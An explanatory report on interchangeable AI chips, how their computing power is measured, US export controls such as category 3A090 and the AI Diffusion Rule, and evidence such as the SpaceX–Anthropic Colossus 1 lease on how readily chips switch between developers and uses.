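# Interchangeable AI chips, export controls and supply interdiction

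## The chips, how their power is measured, and the export rules

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium compete with them. Companies competing to build the most capable AI often use identical chips, and sometimes rent them from the same cloud provider. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful chips, chiefly to limit what China's armed forces and AI developers can build. These rules control hardware that is largely interchangeable, since a chip that serves one developer, country or purpose can often serve another.

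### What the chips do

Running a large AI model takes a very long series of multiplications and additions. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). An ordinary processor does these steps in small batches. An AI chip has hundreds of circuits, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, that each process a small matrix of them at once.

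Developers use the chips for training and inference. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the clearest official account of both. It is an export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. A new model produces meaningless output until it is trained. In training, engineers feed it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the results and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer users' questions. Training a large model is one enormous job that lasts weeks or months, while inference consists of many small jobs that an operator can spread over separate machines. The same chip can do both, and Nvidia sells the H100, its leading chip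 of the early 2020s, for training, inference and scientific work such as matching DNA sequences.

No single chip has enough memory or speed for a frontier model, one at or near the leading edge of capability. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs thirteen of them just to hold the weights. Speed is the larger obstacle. A training run of 10^26 operations, a round figure for a large run, would take one H100 about 1,600 years at its peak rate. With 10,000 H100s it would take about two months, and longer in practice because chips seldom run near their peak. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips do. Eight H100s usually share a server, where each can pass 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, and slower links join thousands of servers into a cluster, which Nvidia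 describes as "a single distributed computing engine".

Clusters of this size cost billions of dollars, and many of the developers that use them do not own them, so a rule that applies to a chip's owner does not automatically apply to its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. All but Meta rent part of theirs out. OpenAI's capacity comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic's comes mainly from Amazon and Google, which also competes with it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out that much of Google's computing power is unavailable even to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere.

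Four Nvidia products recur in the debate over controls.

| Product | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 2022 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 2023 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 180 GB | 2024 |
| GB200 (two Blackwell chips and a central processor) | about 10,000 | up to 372 GB | 2024 |

Nvidia's headline figures are often twice the dense rate. The company advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but the chip reaches that rate only with "sparsity", when engineers have set some of a model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern so that the hardware can skip them. Nvidia's H100 datasheet notes that the speed halves without sparsity. For a board of eight B200s, Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity. Halving that and dividing by eight gives a dense rate of 4,500 trillion per chip.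 Lenovo Press, which publishes Lenovo's technical guides, gives the same figure. For the GB200, the hardware vendor Exxact lists 720,000 trillion with sparsity for a rack of 72 chips. That is a dense rate of 5,000 trillion per chip, slightly more than the same family of chip reaches in an eight-chip server.

Several industries help produce a finished chip and put it to use. Nvidia designs the processor, and a foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, fabricates it on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that keeps the processor from spending much of its time waiting for data. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packages into machines, and a cloud company installs the machines in a data centre and rents them out. Governments can regulate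 any of these stages, but fabrication and memory get the most attention because so few companies do them.

### Fungibility

Fungibility is the degree to which one unit of computing power can replace another, regardless of who owns it, where it is or which model it runs. AI chips are less fungible than banknotes, which are almost perfectly fungible, and the degree varies along four dimensions.

AI chips can be fungible between developers, workloads, chip models and locations. A cluster built for one company can work for its rival. Chips bought for inference can be used for training or for simulating weapons. A buyer who cannot get a B200 can make do with several H100s or another company's product. A user in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia in place of a local one, as long as the network connection is adequate.

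Chips can be interchangeable in one of these four ways but not in another, so a control that stops one kind of substitution can miss another. Moving an H100 from one developer to another takes little more than a change of tenant, while switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's may require engineers to rewrite and retune software. A chip's location hardly matters to someone who sends questions to a finished model, but it matters a good deal in a training run, where chips have to exchange data without delay.

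### Two measures of computing power

Researchers mostly compare fleets of different chips using the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One B200 is 4,500 ÷ 1,979, or about 2.3 H100e. Google's seventh-generation TPU has nearly the same ratio, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

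US export law uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it in a rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Datasheet speeds already include the 2, so in practice one multiplies the dense datasheet speed by the number of bits. This gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, for the H100 and 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, for the B200.

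A chip's score is its speed multiplied by the bit length because chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. Without this adjustment, a manufacturer could change the score by choosing which speed to quote. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, so 990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8 both give a score of about 15,800.

The two measures usually rank chips in the same order, but they can differ because H100e counts only 8-bit speed, while the rule uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200, has the same 8-bit speed and therefore the same 2.3 H100e. At 4 bits, it is 50% faster than the B200. By Nvidia's figures, a board of eight B300s performs 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 13,500 trillion per chip, which gives each chip a TPP of 54,000.

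Both measures also count only peak arithmetic. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, which helps a good deal in running large models, yet the two chips have identical scores. Nvidia's published comparisons suggest that H100e is a fair guide to how much training a fleet can do but only a rough guide to how many users it can serve. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, has a preliminary rating of 17,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, 3.9 times that of the B200. For training, the company projects that one Rubin chip will do the work of four B200s, which is close to that ratio. For inference, it projects up to ten times the output, though that comparison favors Rubin by using its sparse speed and the B200's dense speed. Nvidia also cites benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the B200 ran one openly downloadable model at about $0.02 per million tokens (the word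 fragments that models read and write), against $0.09 on the H100. That is a 4.5-fold difference in cost between chips whose H100e ratio is 2.3, although the two ran different software, which may explain some of the gap.

### What an export licence is, and what 3A090 covers

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. In the United States, BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and a company must apply for a licence before exporting one of them to a listed destination. Officials review some applications under a "presumption of approval" and others under a "presumption of denial", which usually amounts to a ban. The licence requirement also covers resale from one foreign country to another. The foreign direct product rule extends it to many goods made abroad with American technology, which can include chips fabricated in Taiwan.

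AI chips have their own entry on the list, category 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it on 7 October 2022 for exports to China and Macau. At first, a chip needed a licence if it was above a processing threshold of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, which it could sell to China without a licence. A year later, BIS wrote that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The October 2023 rule removed the connection speed test. It kept the processing threshold of 4,800, defined the processing measure more clearly as TPP, and added a test of processing power relative to chip area.

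Under the 2023 text, a chip falls into the stricter part of the category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the B200's is seven and a half times. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 19. BIS added this second test to stop buyers from substituting many small chips for a restricted one. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-centre chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large systems.

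Neither test depends on what the buyer wants the chip for. BIS gave military reasons for the controls, citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and surveillance. But it also wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces, had made it much harder to identify sales that would be only for civil use. The same H100 can train a shopping assistant and then work on a missile's guidance software without modification. An official reading a licence application has only the buyer's word for what happens after delivery, but can check the chip's speed on its datasheet. Officials can therefore apply a test based on speed, but it catches Chinese companies with purely commercial plans along with weapons laboratories.

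The rules still take some account of a chip's purpose, which mostly means the market its manufacturer had in mind. The 2023 text exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800, which covers most gaming cards. A few powerful ones, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, exceeded that limit. BIS allowed exports of these cards and of weaker data-centre chips to China after a 25-day review, but never to military users.

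BIS's 2023 rule extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries, with a presumption of approval for most of them, and tightened it for companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory. In January 2026 it eased the rules for certain chips bound for China, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The current list of destinations dates from November 2026 and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

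### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious of the American rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never put into practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured buyers. Officials would have judged applications by the destination, the quantity of computing power and the buyer's security. The rule was also the first to extend export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS wanted a worldwide licence requirement because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where exports needed no licence. It also held that even sales to a trusted buyer in an allied country carried some risk of theft or diversion (the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a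 buyer whom the rules bar).

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. It also said it would tell its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

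The replacement took eighteen months, and the rule formally remained in place until then. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, whether the announcement counted as a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the office answered that the planned rescission was not yet a final act that Congress could review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule in its own right. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a partial rescission to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

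A rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the two parts that survived are a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

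## How easily the same chips switch between developers

In May 2026 SpaceX let a rival frontier developer, Anthropic, take over Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI that February. xAI had fitted out the site in an old factory to train and run its Grok models, and had the first chips working in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic rents the site to run its Claude models, which compete with Grok.

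### The Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic was to receive all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month, and it raised its customers' usage limits the same day. Tom Brown of Anthropic said the company would start increasing Claude's use of the site "in the next few days", Techopedia reported. By comparison, SpaceX's prospectus gives about two years as the industry benchmark for building a new 100-megawatt data centre. Claude already ran on Nvidia chips, as well as on Google's and Amazon's, which probably helped because Anthropic's engineers had working software for the site's hardware.

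Colossus 1 holds a mixture of chips. Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Based on the speeds in Nvidia's datasheets, that is about 250,000 H100 equivalents if the GB200 figure counts individual processors, or about 300,000 if it counts GB200 units, which hold two processors each. Epoch AI's estimate for the site is also about 300,000.

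Anthropic's announcement gave no price, but SpaceX had to disclose one to investors. Under the terms in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramps up. Bloomberg puts the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) and found that the price covered about 325,000 chips, not only in Colossus 1 but also in its newer neighbour, Colossus 2. That is about $3,850 per chip per month, or a little over $5 an hour.

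Musk described the same arrangement as a 180-day lease. The two accounts are compatible because either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. Under the enlarged deal, neither company could give notice before January 2027.

Press reports give three explanations for why SpaceX let Anthropic, a competitor, have Colossus 1. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook says that Grok never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cites unnamed people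 familiar with the matter who said that SpaceX had wanted to train on three sites at once and could not make Colossus 1 work well with the others. All three explanations could be true. If Ludlow's sources are right, the site was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX because Anthropic wanted it for a different job.

SpaceX has since agreed to provide Google with about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month, according to Fortune (2026). It also agreed to provide a smaller developer, Reflection AI, with capacity at $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by late November SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI took up capacity originally intended for Musk,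 according to Axios.

SpaceX has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its chips are easy to reassign. In May, the SEC asked why the company had not filed its Anthropic contracts. SpaceX replied that its business did not depend on them, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could serve its own models, Cape Fear Advisors reports. SpaceX had a reason to argue this, since it would have had to file any contract on which its business substantially depended. But its deals with Google and Reflection AI suggest that other customers did want the capacity.

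The lease is good evidence that chips can switch easily between developers for inference, but weaker evidence that they can for training. Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve its subscribers, which suits a mixed collection of chips. Nobody has shown that Anthropic could have trained its next model there just as quickly. Even so, a developer that moves its inference to rented chips can free its other chips for training.

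### Who uses the world's AI chips

Colossus 1 is about 2% of the world's working AI capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so the estimate of those in operation is lower, at about 16 million if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six.

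The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of that.

| Developer | Estimated capacity at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100e | Its disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power |
| Anthropic | 1 million H100e or more | A rival's estimate of its power, its reported spending, and one large Amazon site |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 H100e | The known size of its Colossus sites |
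| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million working H100e | Google's statement that about half its AI capacity goes to its cloud business |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of the 2.3 million H100e that Meta had bought | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

The OpenAI figure is the firmest. OpenAI disclosed the total electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI converted this into a chip count at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, based on the power needs of Nvidia's servers and an assumed mix of old and new models. Spending gives a separate check. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e. If the fleet grew evenly, OpenAI paid about $1.70 per H100e per hour. Epoch AI considers the two methods broadly consistent.

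For Anthropic, the same two methods give different estimates. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's, which would imply roughly 1.25 million H100e. But Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would imply about 700,000. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, so the annual bill understates its capacity in December. Epoch AI also knows of about 500,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus in Indiana, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere. One million H100e or more is therefore plausible, though the higher estimate relies on a competitor's memo.

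Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, and neither says how many its AI laboratory gets. In its later work on chip users, Epoch AI handles such gaps with Monte Carlo models. A computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity, such as the power or price per chip, calculates the developer's capacity, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI then reports the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results. That range reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, but the ranges chosen for the inputs still involve some guesswork. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are among the least certain.

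"Less than half" could also be slightly wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had an estimated 20 to 30% of working capacity, and the laboratories at Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add as much as 5%. If all these figures are at the high end, the five developers reach half. The estimates also leave out the in-house laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon. They do not yet include Chinese developers either, because the later work began with American ones.

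Many of the remaining chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads a user sees. Instagram's feed runs on big transformers, the same type of model behind chatbots, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that Meta split its chips about equally between recommendation and frontier AI. Other chips run open-weight models, generate images and sound, or are used in robotics and biology. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of these uses.

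Chips with these other uses matter for hardware controls because they could be switched to frontier AI. A chip that ranks advertisements today could run a chatbot next month if someone paid enough for it. Meta moved towards frontier AI in late 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". A government that wanted to limit the computing power available for frontier models would have to count more than the chips that frontier developers hold now.

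The capacity a developer could rent elsewhere is already in use, and it may shrink as a share of the world's total. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that new customers were bidding against existing ones. OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's capacity and these growth rates continue. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, leaving a much smaller share for a developer that lost its supplier to rent from others.

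### Chinese models on Nvidia chips

A chip works the same whichever country its user is in. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia hardware. Among developers that disclose their training hardware, Nvidia is the most common supplier in both China and the United States, although Chinese developers increasingly add domestic chips.

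Chinese open-weight models also run in American companies' own systems. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) described a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. Its examples of American adopters included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. A company that downloads one of these models can run it on the Nvidia chips it already owns or rents. No chip crosses a border, so a licence requirement for chip exports does not apply. The Chinese developer gains users this way, but not computing power for training its next model.

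### Why a large training run is harder to move

Ludlow's account of Colossus 1 points to the main technical limit on switching, which is that all the chips in a large training run must keep pace with one another. Engineers usually put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and give each group a different slice of the data. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change, then the groups average their results over the network and update every copy. The next step can't begin until they have all finished, so the slowest group limits the speed of the whole run.

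When an H100 and a GB200 processor that is 2.5 times as fast get equal slices of data, the GB200 spends 60% of each step waiting for the H100 to finish. Engineers can reduce the waiting by giving faster chips more data, but they then have to tune the software for each generation of chip.

Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Mirae report, blames this waiting for xAI reportedly getting only 11% of the theoretical output of its chips, against 40% or more at Meta and Google. But waiting would explain only a small part of the 89% shortfall. If every processor in Mirae's estimated mix ran at the speed of an H100, the site would lose between 12% and 20% of its theoretical output, depending on how one counts the GB200s. Axios, which credits the 11% figure to the technology publication The Information, says it is unclear how much of it reflects a lack of demand. Mirae was also among the banks selling SpaceX's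 shares, so it had an interest in saying that the chips were sound and only needed a different tenant.

Mixing chips wastes more computing power when a company combines an old site with a new one. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including about 250,000 at Colossus 2. Ludlow reports that Colossus 2 mostly uses chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, so it would have needed only about 100,000 of them to reach that capacity. If SpaceX had used both sites for one training run and given each chip an equal slice of data, about 340,000 chips would all have worked at the pace of an H100, providing about 340,000 H100e. SpaceX would have more than doubled its hardware to get about 35% more training than Colossus 2 could do alone.

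Sending data between sites is a separate problem. A model with a trillion weights produces a trillion adjustments at each step, or two terabytes of data at two bytes each. A connection between sites that carried a terabit a second would take 16 seconds to send them once, while one H100's links inside a server would take about two seconds. Colossus 1 is more than ten miles from the other two sites, and Ludlow's sources blamed delays on those links, made worse by ageing network equipment. Light crosses ten miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the capacity and age of the equipment probably mattered more than the distance.

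Chips in one cluster are more useful for training than the same chips spread across many sites. A developer that rents 1,000 chips in each of 100 places has as many H100e as one with 100,000 chips in a single building, but if it uses them all for one training run, they exchange data much more slowly. Anyone replacing a lost training cluster therefore has to find a large block of similar chips on one fast network, and such blocks are much scarcer than chips for rent.

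Mixing chips causes fewer problems for inference than for training. An operator can send one user's question to a server of H100s and another's to a server of GB200s, and the slower server processes fewer questions. Anthropic could therefore make good use of a mixture that was awkward for a single large training run.

Memory still sets some limits. A server of eight H200s holds 1,128 gigabytes, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights and a modest amount of working data. An operator with only H100s has to either compress the same model to fit on one server or spread it over two, which exchange data for every word they produce.

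### Moving a model to another make of chip

Colossus 1 required no change of chip family. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium takes more work, most of it in software.

A model's weights are numbers that can be copied to any machine, but the code that runs them on a chip is less portable. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon have their own compilers, which translate a general description of the model into instructions for their hardware. Many developers write that description in PyTorch or JAX, frameworks that support several makes of chip, so they do not have to rewrite all their code when they switch.

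Developers who switch to another company's chips have to replace the parts of their software that they tuned by hand. To get the most from a cluster, engineers write small programs called kernels for the operations that a model repeats most often, such as the attention calculation that relates each word to the others. The best design for a kernel depends on how much memory is close to the chip's arithmetic circuits and how quickly data reaches them. A kernel written for an H100 will not run on a TPU, and a direct translation may run slowly. Engineers also have to decide again how to divide the model among chips, because each company connects its chips differently and supplies its own software for exchanging data between them.

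Then they have to check that the model's answers are still as good. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 leaves it there. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the answer is 2,050. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies accumulate as data passes through the model. Ríos and colleagues cite research that found accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, partly because of the inference hardware.

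In a test by Epoch AI, the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored from about 0% to 85% on the same set of science questions, depending on which company ran it. Rounding is unlikely to explain a score near zero. The companies' whole set-ups differed, including their software, and a fault in any part can ruin the answers. The test is stronger evidence that models need to be run carefully than that any particular chip is unsuitable.

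Large developers consider the effort worthwhile. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia hardware. Ríos and colleagues found public reports linking OpenAI to all three chip families. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips it used for which model, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much work switching chips takes.

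Much of the work of switching to a new family of chips comes at the beginning. Once a developer has good kernels and tests for TPUs, it can move later models to them with less work, especially if those models resemble the earlier ones. A company that already uses several families can shift work between them when one becomes scarce or expensive. A small company whose software depends on CUDA may need months to switch, as well as specialists it does not have. The ease of switching therefore depends partly on the developer, and the largest developers, the main concern of many proposed controls, are often the best prepared.

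### How much developers disclose about their chips

Researchers often cannot tell from a published model what hardware produced it. Ríos and colleagues examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, as of early May 2026. They searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked research paper. Software looked for strong clues, such as references to CUDA or to Google's TPU library, and passed weaker clues to a language model to judge.

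There was no usable evidence of the training hardware for more than 40% of the 3,876 models in the final count. Nvidia was by far the most common supplier among the rest, with evidence of its chips in 1,581 models, at least two-thirds of those with any evidence. Among the notable laboratories, only the Chinese company Zhipu AI documented using Huawei's Ascend chips, although news reports say that others have used them too.

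The audit may overstate Nvidia's share. A reference to CUDA in a code repository can mean that the developer trained the model on Nvidia chips, or only that the instructions assume users have them. The most-downloaded models are also not necessarily the most capable, or the ones that took the most computing power to train. The finding about secrecy is better supported, because it matches Epoch AI's data on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer.

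Export enforcement officials can seldom learn from a model's documentation whether its developer used restricted chips. A developer that used them unlawfully has a reason to hide it, and the omission does not stand out because many law-abiding developers don't disclose which chips they used either.

### The four kinds of fungibility compared

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. "High" means a switch takes days or weeks and loses little performance. "Medium" means it takes substantial engineering or loses a noticeable part of the output. "Low" means it is rarely practical.

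| Kind of fungibility | Rating | What makes a switch easy | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between developers | High | The new tenant already has software for the same chips, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1 | The chips are in use, and the newcomer has to outbid someone or wait |
| Between workloads | High from training to inference; medium in the other direction | Separate requests can go to separate servers, even of different generations | Training needs a large block of similar chips on one fast network |
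| Between chip models | High within Nvidia's range for inference; medium for training or for a change of manufacturer | Nvidia's generations share CUDA, and some developers already support several manufacturers | Slow chips hold back fast ones, memory differs, and a new manufacturer means new kernels and tests |
| Between locations | High for inference; low for splitting one training run between distant sites | Questions and answers are small and travel quickly over the internet | Training sites have to exchange terabytes of data, and some customers must keep their data in their own country |

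## The view that one control reaches every developer

On this view, interchangeable hardware makes export controls stronger, because a government that controls the chips all rival developers need has power over every one of them. A rule on AI chips covers DeepSeek, Alibaba and any Chinese company founded next year, whatever models they plan to build. Supporters of this view include academic researchers, the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), members of both parties in Congress, and Anthropic, which competes for the same chips.

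### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the argument in most detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues rate each input on four properties that make control practical.

| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
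|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large amounts of computing power are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about as much as 20,000 American homes. Satellite images can usually show such a site, though not what its computers are doing, and a determined owner might hide one underground.

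Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and because two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Computing power is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speeds, which is all that a threshold such as total processing performance (TPP) requires. They can't measure a research team's talent this way. Supply is also concentrated enough that a government can watch a handful of sellers instead of thousands of buyers, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

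These properties matter because developers cannot do without the chips. Sastry and colleagues cite data showing that the computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Developers paid for this growth because larger training runs reliably produced better models.

The paper argues that controlling computing power is feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying today's export controls are wise. Its authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, say they disagree among themselves about which policies are desirable.

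### A rule that does not depend on the model

A government that regulates models directly has to judge each new version and each competing model separately. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of security concerns. The Commerce Department lifted them less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An official applying the chip rule, by contrast, needs to know only the chip's specifications, who is buying it and where it is going.

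A rule on chips also takes effect before a model exists. Sastry and colleagues argue that this matters because a finished model is hard to contain. Training takes thousands of chips, but a few can run a copy, and theft or an open release can spread copies around the world. A regulator who waits for the finished model may have to find every copy. For some dangers, even one copy could be enough, such as one that helped someone design a new pathogen. Governments already regulate the ingredients of chemical weapons for similar reasons.

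A rule on hardware can still apply when a different developer starts using that hardware. If the United States had required owners of large clusters to report their customers, SpaceX would have had to report Anthropic when Anthropic began using Colossus 1. A rule written for Grok would not have applied to Anthropic.

Some evidence suggests that the export rules have constrained many Chinese developers at once. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" in AI. Feith, a former national security official now at the Hudson Institute, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. These companies compete with one another and build different models. They have a reason to complain because they would like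 the rules relaxed, but admitting a shortage could put off customers and investors.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) bases a statistical argument on Epoch AI's finding that, since late 2021, American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese laboratories threefold. If those rates continued for three years, the gap would widen by a factor of about 4.6. But the first chip controls came in October 2022, almost a year after the Chinese slowdown began, so something else must have started it, though the controls may have prolonged it.

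Better algorithms weaken any control on chips, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues in reply that algorithms multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it, and that developers need chips to discover better algorithms. If every developer's algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps that advantage. This is a good reply if the aim is to stay ahead, but a weaker one if the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, such as being able to give useful help with a weapon, because the developer with fewer chips will reach that level later. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest that controls may determine when and to whom a capability spreads, but not whether it spreads.

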